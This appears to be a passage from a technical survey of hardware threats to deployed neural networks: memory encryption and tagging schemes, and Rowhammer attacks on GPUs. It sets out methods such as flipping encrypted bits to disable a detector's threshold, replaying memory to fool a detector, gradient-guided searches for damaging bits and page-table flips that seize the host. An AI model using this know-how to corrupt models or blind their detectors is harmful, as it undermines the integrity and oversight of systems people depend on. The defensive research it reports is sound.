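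The demonstration shows what a privileged attacker can do, but it doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable to one. Separate evidence suggests that attackers could realistically get in through management controllers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the company runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from several large makers and counted about 86,000 controllers that anyone on the internet could reach.

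Both partners have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells software that checks the firmware of GPU servers and monitors them for tampering, which is the remedy its findings recommend. Eclypsium (2025) announced in December that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme for start-ups. NVIDIA announced its own security platform at about the time of the demonstration. These interests are a reason for caution about how common or urgent the problem is, but they don't cast doubt on the technical result, since nobody disputes that a component with access to memory can change its contents.

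*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls the problem "an integrity gap" between the file that the machine verified and the state that produces its answers. Attackers can exploit this gap more easily to disable a detector than to alter a language model, because changing one threshold is easier than finding suitable changes among billions of weights.

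*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input–output devices among the layers that control a running model. A chain of checks that covers only the main processor misses several of these layers. Server owners therefore need secure boot on every component that can write to main memory, including the management controllers, and need to keep memory-access protections on after installation.

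## Encrypting and authenticating weights in external memory

Access controls can stop other components of a machine from rewriting a model in DRAM, but they don't protect against someone who probes the wires between the processor and the DRAM, or who removes the memory and reads it elsewhere. To resist these attacks, a secure processor encrypts every block of data before it leaves the chip and checks every block that comes back.

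### Reading, changing and restoring data

The simplest attack is to read the weights, either as they cross the bus or from the DRAM itself. The theft mentioned earlier, from the cooled host memory of a commercial edge accelerator, was a cold-boot attack, which reads the DRAM. According to Lee and colleagues, the attackers also had to know how the software lays out a model in memory. Knowing the layout helped them find the weights and correct bits that had faded. The layout can be public if the accelerator uses an open-source protocol to communicate with its host. Encrypting only the accelerator's own DRAM would not have stopped the attackers, because they took the model from the host's memory.

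An attacker can also change the data. A probe that can drive the bus wires can alter values in transit, and electromagnetic pulses or lasers can flip bits inside the DRAM. Software can also flip bits through Rowhammer, without physical access.

In a replay attack, the attacker records memory contents and restores them later. Suppose a chip stores the classifier's intermediate values in DRAM for the detector to read. The attacker records the values for a benign image, then presents an adversarial one and restores the recorded values before the detector reads them. The detector evaluates the benign image while the system acts on the adversarial one. Because the chip wrote every value the detector reads, a check for forged data would not detect the attack.

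### Counter-mode encryption

The usual cipher is AES, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. A chip could simply apply it to each 16-byte piece of the weights, but equal pieces would then look equal in memory, and neural networks contain many zeros. The chip would also have to wait for the data to arrive before it could start decrypting. Secure processors therefore commonly use counter mode:

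C = P XOR AES_K(address, version number)

P is the original data, C is the encrypted data, and K is a key that never leaves the chip. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The pad is the output of AES, and applying XOR with the same pad again turns C back into P. The chip already knows the address and the version number, so it can compute the pad while the DRAM is still fetching the data.

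The same pad must never encrypt two different values, because an attacker could XOR the two encrypted values to cancel out the pad (C₁ XOR C₂ = P₁ XOR P₂). Including the address gives every location its own pad. The version number increases with each write, so a location gets a new pad every time its contents change.

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing chosen bits. Suppose the detector's threshold is 20, or 00010100 in binary, and the pad is 10110011. The attacker flips the first bit of the encrypted byte:

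00010100 XOR 10110011 = 10100111 → 00100111, and 00100111 XOR 10110011 = 10010100 = 148

The threshold has risen from 20 to 148. The attacker needed to know where the threshold is stored, but not its value, the pad or the key.

### Tags and hash trees

An authentication tag reveals this change. The chip computes it with a keyed function H, using a second secret key:

T = H(C, address, version number)

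The chip stores the tag with the data and recomputes it on every read. With an 8-byte tag, a random guess succeeds once in about 18 billion billion attempts. The tag covers the address, so an attacker cannot swap two authentic blocks. It also covers the version number, which prevents an attacker from restoring an old block as long as the chip knows the current version number.

A general-purpose processor can write to any block any number of times, so it needs a separate version number for each block. Intel's original SGX, which isolates programs from the operating system, uses a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block. These numbers take up 11% as much space as the data, which is too much to keep on the chip. But if they are stored in DRAM, an attacker can restore the old data, tag and version number together, and they will match.

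A hash tree lets the chip detect when an attacker has restored old data in external memory. In Intel's version, one 64-byte line holds eight version numbers and a tag that protects them. Each line has its own version number, stored in a line one level higher, and so on up to a root that stays on the chip. If an attacker restores an old line, it no longer matches the number above it. Restoring the line above as well only moves the mismatch up a level, and an attacker outside the chip cannot restore the root.

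The running example's classifier and detector have 4.32 MB of weights, which fill 67,500 blocks of 64 bytes. Their version numbers need 8,438 lines. The tree levels above them need 1,055, 132, 17 and 3 lines, and the root is on the chip. To read one block, the chip may need to fetch a tag and five of these lines, although it can stop at any line it has already checked and cached. The tree takes up about 617 KB and the tags another 540 KB, so full protection adds 27% to the memory the weights need.

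### The choice of block size

A tag is the same size however much data it covers, so using larger blocks takes less total space for tags. The table assumes 8-byte tags and one-byte weights. The last column shows how much data the chip must fetch, including the tag, when it needs only 64 bytes.

| Data per tag | Tags for 4.32 MB | Share of the weights | Fetched for 64 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 540 KB | 12.5% | 72 bytes |
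| 512 bytes | 67.5 KB | 1.6% | 520 bytes |
| 1,024 bytes | 33.8 KB | 0.8% | 1,032 bytes |

The chip has to read a whole block to check any part of it, because the tag depends on every byte. To change part of a block, it also has to fetch the rest so it can compute the new tag. Large blocks therefore suit a classifier that reads each layer's weights from beginning to end, but they work poorly for a detector such as Ptolemy, which goes back to recompute a few products for the neurons identified as important.

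Even with regular access, a chip can fetch unneeded data when two layers divide the same data differently. A convolutional layer applies small filters at every position of an image, and a chip with little memory processes the image in overlapping tiles. In an example from Xuan and colleagues' November 2026 scheduling study, a layer reads its input in tiles of a different shape from those the previous layer wrote. The chip has to fetch 48 values to get one input tile if each tag covers one written tile, but only 20 if the compiler cuts the tagged blocks along the boundaries of both shapes.

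The compiler can do this because the order of all memory accesses is known in advance. With a 64 KB on-chip buffer, the simulated accelerator ran faster than with tile-sized blocks, by up to 11.2% on AlexNet, 13.6% on ResNet-18 and 34.3% on MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices. In its current form, the method does not work for models whose tiles change while they run, such as a language model that processes texts of varying length.

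### Version numbers without a tree

The order of accesses also makes the hash tree unnecessary. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), now usually written MGX, presents a design in which the accelerator works out version numbers from information it already has. The accelerator writes the weights once, when it loads the model, and afterwards only reads them, so one on-chip counter can serve as the version number for all the weights. The counter increases when the owner loads new ones. Sharing the number is safe because the address still gives every location a different pad.

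Intermediate values change with each picture, but in a predictable way. MGX forms their version number by joining a count of the pictures processed to the number of the layer that wrote them. If a layer writes partial results several times, each write gets its own version number. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the picture, the scheme covers networks of up to 256 layers, more than ResNet-110 needs. At 30 pictures a second, it would take about 76 million years to run out of numbers.

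The replay attack now fails because the recorded values carry the count of an earlier picture. The chip needs no tree because it keeps its counters in registers, where an attacker with a probe cannot reach them. The scheme also works when the accelerator skips some data depending on the input, as long as it never uses the same count for two writes to one address. The accelerator chooses new keys for each session, so resetting the counters does not repeat any pads. Once the old key is gone, a cold-boot attacker also cannot decrypt data left in the DRAM.

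Hua and colleagues simulated MGX on CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator for Xilinx FPGAs, with LeNet, AlexNet, GoogleNet and ResNet-50. Conventional protection, with 64-byte blocks, a hash tree and a 4 KB cache for tags and version numbers, increased memory traffic by 29.0% and running time by 15%. MGX increased traffic by 0.8% and running time by less than 1%. Each MGX tag covered 1,024 bytes, so the extra traffic is almost exactly the size of the tags. A larger cache hardly helped the conventional design, because the weights stream through the chip once per image and the cache discards their tags before the next image.

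### GuardNN's prototype

The same group built part of this design in hardware in *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), adding encryption to the CHaiDNN accelerator on an FPGA. Throughput on AlexNet, GoogleNet, ResNet and VGG fell by 0.2% to 3.1%, mainly because the three AES circuits were slightly slower than the memory. Adding a fourth circuit reduced the largest loss to 1.9%. Each AES circuit added 8.2% to the accelerator's look-up tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, so three added about a quarter.

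GuardNN also protects the weights from the host computer. The model's owner sends them encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. The accelerator then encrypts them again under its memory key, which takes 2.2 to 43.3 ms per session for the four networks. The host still decides which layer runs next, so a dishonest host can make the accelerator produce incorrect results. It cannot make the accelerator reveal the weights, because none of the accelerator's instructions outputs unencrypted data.

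This allows GuardNN to offer a lower-overhead mode that encrypts data without authenticating it. This mode is enough for an owner who only wants to keep the weights secret, but it is unsuitable for a system with a detector, because an attacker could still raise the detection threshold by flipping an encrypted bit.

The FPGA prototype implements only this mode, which has no tags. The group simulated the version with tags on an accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU. Tags and encryption together increased memory traffic by 2.4%, against 35.3% for conventional protection. The paper gives the average slowdown as "1.05%", but this is probably a misprint for 1.05 times the original running time, a 5% increase. Its comparison table lists 1.05 times for VGG, and the text elsewhere gives this as 5%.

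### One tag for a whole layer

MGX and GuardNN still fetch tags from memory. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that traffic by using XOR to combine the tags of all the blocks in a layer. The chip computes the block tags as the data arrives and compares only the combined result with a stored 8-byte value. For ResNet-110, these values would take less than 1 KB, so they could stay on the chip.

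Combining tags with XOR creates a weakness, because the result does not depend on the order of the inputs. If each tag covered only the encrypted data, an attacker could rearrange the blocks in a layer without changing the combined tag. SeDA prevents this by making each tag also cover the block's address, version number, layer and position.

The slowdowns in the table are averages over 13 models, including a transformer and models for image classification and speech recognition. They come from simulations of two accelerators, one with the dimensions of Google's first TPU and the other with those of a phone chip. The energy figures cover only memory accesses and come from the 2026 co-design paper by Xuan and colleagues, which develops SeDA further and reports the same slowdowns.

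| Protection | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, phone | Extra energy, server | Extra energy, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Hash tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| SeDA and its successor | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | Under 1.6% |

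Larger blocks save more time than removing the tree does. A chip with a tree and 512-byte blocks is faster than MGX with 64-byte blocks, but it uses more energy. MGX's 4.3% on the server chip also supports reading GuardNN's average as 5%, since both simulations modelled the same TPU.

These results depend on encryption keeping pace with the memory. In their November study, Xuan and colleagues assumed an AES circuit that needs 11 clock cycles per 16 bytes. With this circuit, doubling the memory's bandwidth brought almost no improvement because encryption limited the chip's speed.

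### A risky shortcut in the encryption

SeDA also tries to use fewer AES circuits, but its security argument for this is weak. Ordinary counter mode computes a new pad for every 16 bytes, so a 64-byte block needs four AES operations. SeDA computes one pad for the whole block and XORs it with a different round key for each 16-byte piece. AES derives its round keys from the main key, so they change only when the main key does.

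The 2026 co-design paper argues that a random-looking pad still looks random after XOR with a fixed secret. This is true of each piece on its own, but two pieces of the same block share the pad, and it cancels out when an attacker combines them:

C₁ XOR C₂ = P₁ XOR P₂ XOR k₁ XOR k₂

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two round keys. If an attacker can guess both pieces in a single block, for example because they contain only zeros, the equation gives k₁ XOR k₂. The attacker can then work out how the corresponding pieces differ in any other block where the chip uses the same two round keys. The 2026 version chooses among combinations of round keys, which makes it harder for the attacker to track which keys were used where but does not give each piece an independent pad. Mixing the address and version number into the main key before deriving the round keys would do that, but *SeDA* mentions this option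 as a way to produce more pads.

Designers of large chips have little reason to take this risk. Hua and colleagues estimate that 344 small AES circuits could match the memory bandwidth of Google's first TPU while adding 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. The saving is more tempting on a small FPGA, where three circuits use a quarter as much logic as the whole accelerator. The layer tags do not depend on the shortcut, so a designer can use them with ordinary counter mode.

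### Computing before the check is complete

With one tag per layer, the chip detects a change only after it has used the altered weights. SeDA and its successor also describe a single tag for all the model's weights, which gives a result only at the end of the inference. Late detection is safe if the chip can discard everything it computed from the altered weights, so the system must withhold both the classifier's answer and the detector's verdict until the last check succeeds. A vehicle that acts on an answer a few milliseconds before then loses this protection.

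The alternative is to check each block before using it, but then the chip needs buffers large enough for whole blocks and may have to wait for them to fill. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for language models with low-precision weights. It divides the weights into 256-byte units and stores a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each unit. These small checks let the chip start computing early. Each 8 KB also has a full 16-byte tag, and the chip releases no result until it has verified that tag.

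Hiding the checks changes some weights slightly. The software chooses the changes that do the least harm and adjusts later weights to compensate. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Putting the checks in fixed positions increased the perplexity of TinyLlama, a small language model, by 29.5%, while SILK's method increased it by 0.07%.

The chip uses a unit's weights only after the next unit has also passed its check. That check depends on the contents of both units, so altering the first disrupts both checks. An attacker has about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting altered weights into the calculation before 64 failures lock the key. In detailed circuit simulations, reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small language model, took 0.41% longer than without protection, compared with 1.95% longer for a conventional scheme with separate tags.

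SILK is much less efficient when the chip needs only a small part of the weights. Each check depends on the units before it, so the chip must read from the start of an 8 KB segment. Fetching 512 bytes from a random position moved 8.7 times as much data as the chip needed. The checking circuits and their buffers also take up a quarter as much area as the small accelerator they protect. SILK does not encrypt anything. For an image classifier on a larger chip, MGX with blocks of 512 or 1,024 bytes is simpler and also encrypts the weights.

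### What encrypted traffic reveals

An attacker with a probe can still see which addresses the chip uses, when it uses them, and whether it reads or writes. Lee and colleagues explain how this reveals a network's structure. When the chip starts reading addresses it has just written, one layer has ended and the next has begun. Addresses that the chip only reads hold weights. The size of each region gives the approximate size of each layer.

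Oblivious RAM hides the access pattern by constantly moving data and adding unnecessary accesses, but it has high overhead. Hua and colleagues instead treat the model's structure as public. They argue that the access pattern reveals nothing about the values of the weights or the inputs, because an ordinary accelerator makes the same accesses for every picture. Treating the structure as public is reasonable for a well-known classifier such as ResNet-110, whose structure anyone can look up.

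The argument does not apply to every detector. Ptolemy's memory accesses depend on which neurons were important, and Sterneck and colleagues' detector stops the calculation early for flagged pictures. If the chip keeps the relevant data in external memory, someone watching the bus could learn the detector's verdict and perhaps something about the picture. A detector that always performs the same operations, like Vashagh and Razavi-Far's, does not have this problem.

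Tags do not protect availability either, because anyone who can change a single bit on the bus can make a check fail and force the chip to discard its work. The protection also ends at the edge of the chip, because the multiply-accumulate units need unencrypted numbers. Lee and colleagues cite an attack on ordinary processors that kept the on-chip SRAM powered while the rest of the chip was off, then read out its contents. They think it might also work on accelerators, although nobody had demonstrated that when they wrote.

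### Commercial processors and replay

Many commercial processors encrypt their memory without a hash tree or on-chip version numbers. Intel's original SGX used a hash tree but could protect only 128 MB. According to Hua and colleagues, neural networks ran 5 to 20 times slower within this limit. Intel removed the tree from its later server processors so protected programs could use far more memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, also encrypts memory without a tree.

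These products use a form of AES that depends on the address but not on a version number. Flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a whole 16-byte piece instead of changing a chosen bit, which makes it much harder for an attacker to raise a threshold to a particular value. But the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, and an old encrypted value remains valid if an attacker puts it back. Intel's TDX, which also protects virtual machines, can add a 28-bit tag to each block. The tag can be used to detect altered data, but not old data restored together with its tag.

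The manufacturers rely on access controls to stop software from restoring old values. Those controls don't stop someone who has connected equipment to the memory bus, and researchers have used this gap to attack several commercial products, as a later section describes. A detector running on such a processor is exposed to replay if strangers can get physical access to the machine, even when the manufacturer advertises encrypted memory.

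### Memory in the same package

Designers disagree about whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM chips in the same package as the processor, needs any of this protection. Some of the GPU threat models that Lee and colleagues cite treat HBM as trusted because it has no exposed bus, but MGX and SeDA treat everything outside the accelerator chip as hostile.

Trusting HBM has a practical advantage because protecting it adds relatively more overhead than protecting ordinary DRAM. Qi and colleagues estimate that moving a bit to or from HBM takes about a fifth of the energy needed for ordinary DRAM, so the checking circuits account for a larger share of the total. In one set of their tests, SILK increased the product of energy and running time by 5.2% with ordinary DRAM and by 12.4% with HBM. A large GPU also needs many more AES circuits to encrypt its much greater flow of data.

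The argument against trusting HBM is that it is still DRAM on separate chips. A well-equipped laboratory can open the package, and Rowhammer can flip bits without access to the wires. The package therefore protects well against someone with a probe and a soldering iron, but the weights could still be changed. Where software attacks are the main concern, a designer could add authentication tags to HBM without encrypting it.

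Data that doesn't fit in HBM needs separate protection, whatever the designer decides about HBM, because a model split between HBM and ordinary DRAM is only as well protected as the part in ordinary DRAM.

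## How bit flips in memory corrupt a model

An attacker can change weights in DRAM without a probe or permission to write to them. A program that reads its own memory often enough can flip bits in another program's memory. A single flip may do nothing or destroy the model, depending largely on how the model stores its numbers.

### The same flip in two number formats

Many models on GPUs use 16-bit floating-point weights. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e, and ten give a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

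w = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f)

The weight 0.03125 is 2^−5, so e is 10, or 01010 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, e becomes 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 2^11 = 2,048, which is 65,536 times larger. Trained weights are nearly always between −2 and 2, where the first exponent bit is 0, so this flip has a similar effect on almost any of them. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinite or "not a number", the code for an invalid result.

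A one-byte integer has no exponent, so no bit flip can push a one-byte weight far outside the range that its row already uses. For example, the number 5 is 00000101, and the top bit of a signed byte stands for −128, so flipping that bit gives 10000101, or −123. With the scale factor of 0.005 from the earlier example, the weight changes from 0.025 to −0.615. That is a large change for that weight, but the same row already has a weight of 0.635.

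The size of the wrong weight matters because each layer adds up products of weights and inputs. In a sum of 64 products, one wrong term of ordinary size often leaves the predicted class unchanged. A weight of 2,048 can produce a term larger than the other 63 combined, and the next layer spreads the error to all its neurons.

The studies described below tested flips in classifiers and language models, not in detectors, so the effects on a detector are inferred here from the arithmetic. A detector network has the same kinds of weights and should be just as fragile. Its threshold is a single number, so no other values can offset an error in it. If a flip changes the top exponent bit of a 16-bit threshold of 0.8 from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes about 52,000 and the detector never raises an alarm. In a threshold of 20, that bit is already 1, so a flip reduces the threshold to 0.0003 and the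 detector rejects practically every picture. If the 20 is stored as a signed byte, flipping the top bit changes it to −108, and the detector again rejects practically every picture.

The owner will soon notice a detector that rejects everything, or a classifier whose answers are no better than chance. A detector that never raises an alarm is harder to notice, because it behaves correctly on pictures that haven't been tampered with. A random flip is unlikely to cause this, because the threshold takes up only 16 bits in the running example, while the weights take up about 35 million. An attacker therefore has to target the threshold's bits specifically.

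### Rowhammer

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a bit, the chip opens its whole row, which lets a little charge leak from neighbouring rows. The chip restores the charge in every row at least every few dozen milliseconds. If a program opens one row often enough between two of these refreshes, weak cells nearby lose so much charge that their bits flip.

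This has become easier as manufacturers have made cells smaller and packed them more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flips appeared after 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, which tries to detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around it.

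The attacker can't choose which cells are weak, because that depends on the individual chip, so they first search their own memory for weak cells. They then have to get the system to put the victim's data in the same place, with a useful bit stored in a weak cell that flips in the right direction.

These attacks require the attacker to run code on the same machine, for example as another customer of a shared GPU. A roadside camera that runs only its maker's software gives an attacker little opportunity to do this, but a server or robot that also runs other people's programs is more exposed. The start-up checks described earlier do not help, because the flips happen after the model has loaded.

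### Finding the damaging bits

Most flips in one-byte weights do little, so attackers have usually selected their bits with a search. The search follows gradients, as PGD does, but changes weights instead of pixels. Let L be the error on a batch of test pictures, and let g be the rate at which L grows as one weight increases. Flipping a given bit changes that weight by a known amount Δw, so the error should change by about

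ΔL ≈ g × Δw

Suppose the stored weight is −3, or 11111101, the scale factor is 0.005 and the gradient g is 3. Flipping the top bit changes the stored value to 125. The weight rises by 128 × 0.005 = 0.64, so the predicted increase in error is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. The search compares bits this way, makes the most damaging flip in a copy of the model, recomputes the gradients and repeats. The result is a short list of bits to flip in the victim's memory. Bit flips can also weaken a language model's safety training.

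Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that such a search requires the exact weights and some test data. The memory must also have a weak cell under every bit in the chain, and the owner must leave the weights unchanged, since further training makes the chain obsolete. For these reasons, a company might reasonably hope that secret one-byte weights are safe from bit flips.

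### An attack that does not need the weights

That hope no longer holds, because Abumandour and colleagues also present CoarseHammer, an attack that uses no weights, gradients or test data. It exploits the way a model with one-byte weights still stores some numbers in more than one byte. In image classifiers, these are mainly the biases, the offsets b in f(Wx + b), which software commonly stores as 32-bit integers. In language models, they include the weights of the normalization steps, which keep values within a workable range between layers.

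An example with invented scale factors shows why the biases are so fragile. A bias's scale factor is the product of those for the weights and the inputs, say 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. A bias of 0.5 is then stored as 5,000, which needs fewer than half of the 32 bits. Flipping the bit worth 2^16 changes the bias by 6.55, and each higher bit changes it by twice as much as the one below. If the layer's outputs range from 0 to 6, an attacker can flip any of the top 16 bits to push the whole channel to one end of its range at every position in the picture.

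Measurements on real models show the same pattern. In ResNet-18, one random flip in a high-precision table reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in the one-byte weights had a median effect of zero. Flips in the table changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for flips in the weights. One-byte weights make up as much as 99.8% of the stored bits in the image and sound classifiers the team tested, so they do protect a model against accidental flips, which mostly land where they do no harm.

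The team tested CoarseHammer on six such classifiers and four language models. When they could place flips freely, between 81.5% and 100% of runs reduced the model to guessing, and the successful runs needed a median of at most 24 flips. In simulated memory with one weak cell per 100 million bits, or about 86 per gigabyte, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks that look for exact bits never succeeded.

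In attacks on a real server with target row refresh, carried out without access to the model file, nine of the ten models fell to a median accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of guessing. The tenth, ResNet-50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, where guessing would give 11.2%. Continued training did not protect the models either. The researchers trained the six classifiers for 50 more rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Four ended at guessing level in every run, and the other two averaged 16.4% and 24.6% accuracy.

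Keeping the weights secret therefore does not protect a model from someone who only wants to ruin it. The attacker still needs the network's structure, but that is often public or recoverable through side channels. Secrecy remains useful against more precise attacks, such as making a classifier mislabel chosen pictures while it stays right on the rest, because the attacker needs to know what the individual weights do. CoarseHammer does not attempt such attacks.

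Encrypting the memory would not reliably stop CoarseHammer. A flip in the encrypted data still flips a bit of the bias or, with the form of AES used in many server processors, scrambles four biases at once. Authentication tags would reveal the change in either case.

The vulnerable numbers take up so little space that a designer could store them in on-chip SRAM, where Rowhammer does not work. ResNet-110 has about 4,150 biases, which take up 17 KB at four bytes each. The scale factors need another 17 KB and should be stored there too, since one flip in a scale factor's exponent multiplies a whole channel of weights by 65,536 or more. So should the detector's biases and threshold. This would not stop an attacker who has the one-byte weights and searches them for damaging bits, but the attacker would again have to meet all the old requirements.

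### From damaged models to control of the host

Before 2025, nobody had shown Rowhammer working on the separate memory of a graphics card, where most large models run. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar did so on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for GPUs. They flipped only eight bits across four banks, which are sections of a memory chip. Later researchers said this took about 30 hours.

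The GPUHammer attack produced only eight bit flips in a graphics card's memory, but they were enough to ruin a model. The team tested five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights and showed that a flip could hit the top exponent bit of a weight. A single flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, and the best classifier fell from 80% to below 0.5%. The attacker was an ordinary user of a shared card whose error-correcting memory was switched off. The project's website also reports that the attack produced no flips on an RTX 3080.

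In 2026 three teams targeted page tables instead of the weights. Page tables translate a program's addresses into physical locations. A bit flip in a page-table entry can make the entry point to another page table, which the attacker's program can then edit to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. An entry also records whether an address is on the graphics card or in the computer's main memory, so the attacker can then reach the host.

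In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues gained read and write access to all of the host's memory this way. They tested 25 cards and found nearly all the RTX A6000s vulnerable, so the first result did not come from one faulty card. A second attack, GeForge, does much the same. Both attacks need the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can use, to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes this as the default setting.

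The third attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), works even with the IOMMU on. The GPU writes only to its own driver's buffers, which the IOMMU permits. According to The Hacker News (2026), the corrupted buffers then trigger bugs in the driver that give the attacker full control of the host.

An attacker with this kind of access no longer depends on where the weak cells are. One well-placed flip in a page table makes every weight readable and lets the attacker set a detector's threshold to any value. The GPUBreach attack extracted weights from a language model. It also changed one branch in the code of NVIDIA's matrix library in GPU memory, which reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0%, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*. The weights were intact, so a checksum of them would not have detected the change.

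### GPUThor and the number of flips

Earlier attacks produced few flips, and attackers could spend many hours looking for a usable one. In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit with a way to open chosen rows about 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer without triggering the memory's defence. With error correction off, four workstation cards produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Blacksmith, a leading attack on the DDR4 memory used with CPUs, has reached 550,000.

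The table compares the five attacks, all on the RTX A6000, using the rates that Lin and colleagues list. The third column applies each rate to the 4.32 MB of weights in the running example, assuming an attacker could hammer all the rows around them.

| Attack | Flips per GB, error correction off | Flips in 4.32 MB | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 0.06 | Not shown |
| GeForge | 18 | 0.07 | With the IOMMU off |
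| GPUBreach | 45 | 0.2 | Even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | 3 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 460 | Even with error correction on |

Hu and colleagues' own average for GDDRHammer, 129 flips per bank, would be about 1,000 per gigabyte, which hardly affects the comparison. Earlier attackers needed luck or careful placement to hit a small model. At GPUThor's rates, the memory holding a small model would probably include hundreds of weak cells. Even the least affected of the four cards had about 850 times as many weak cells as the sparsest memory in the CoarseHammer simulations, although nobody has reported trying CoarseHammer on a GPU.

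On the A6000, GPUThor also cut the total time needed to find a suitable flip and take over the machine from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method to 1.1 minutes.

### How error correction fails at three flips

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which adds check bits to the stored data. ECC stopped all the attacks that came before GPUThor. It takes up 6.25% of the memory, slows the card by up to 10%, and is off by default on GDDR6 cards.

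Suppose an error-correcting memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If it reads 0001, one bit has probably flipped, so it corrects the value to 0000. If it reads 0011, the two valid patterns are equally close, so it can only report an error. If three bits of 0000 flip, it reads 0111, which is closer to 1111, so it returns a 1 without reporting an error. Practical codes need far fewer check bits, but any two of their valid patterns also differ in at least four places, so the memory corrects one flip, reports two and can miscorrect three.

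NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. But eight check bits can correct any single-bit flip and report any double-bit flip in at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes are 128 bits. So either the check bits work together across larger blocks, or the code misses some double-bit flips.

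With ECC off, the four cards together had 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte pieces. The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because their cloud provider did not allow it on the other three. With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. An early article, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), reported 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a day on a single bank, but the revised paper replaces those figures.

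Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that one error an hour, with about 18 minutes to recover from each, would put a cloud server out of service for 5.5 hours a day. The A6000 flagged itself as eligible for replacement after the ninth error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours. If the detector and the classifier run on the same card, these resets are less dangerous than a silent change, because both models stop together.

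The silent corruption was a triple flip that the memory's error correction handled as a single flip, altering a fourth bit. If four flips fell at random among 16-bit floating-point weights, the chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit would be a little under a quarter. An attacker relying on such events to damage a model would wait a long time, so page tables are the more attractive target when ECC is on.

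### Host takeover with ECC on

Lin and colleagues took over the host on all four cards with ECC off. With ECC on, they did so only on the A6000, and only when the attacker was the card's only user. News reports disagree about the results with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a host takeover on all four cards, which the paper does not support.

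The attackers took over the host in two ways. The first used the silent corruption, which happened to be in a position where it could redirect a page-table entry. Nothing crashed, so they continued as in GPUBreach and took over the host with the IOMMU on. The second used uncorrectable errors, of which 26 of the 94 were in suitable positions. The card reports such an error but keeps running for about 10 ms, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted entry. This was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off, but too short for the longer route through the driver.

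Both methods need preparation. Finding usable double and triple flips took about four days on the A6000, after which the attack took less than two minutes. The takeover with both protections on relied on the one triple flip found in four banks of one card. This proves that the takeover is possible but gives little indication of how often an attacker would find such a flip. The A5000, which had the most flips, might be easier to attack, since it produced both triple flips that the team saw with ECC off.

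### Cards and memory types without flips

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on 1 GB of memory on several other cards and saw no flips. The RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and newer Ada generation of workstation cards also use GDDR6, while the RTX 4090 uses GDDR6X and the A30 uses HBM2. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA likewise found no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e. The article also says the researchers saw none on GDDR7, but their paper names no GDDR7 card.

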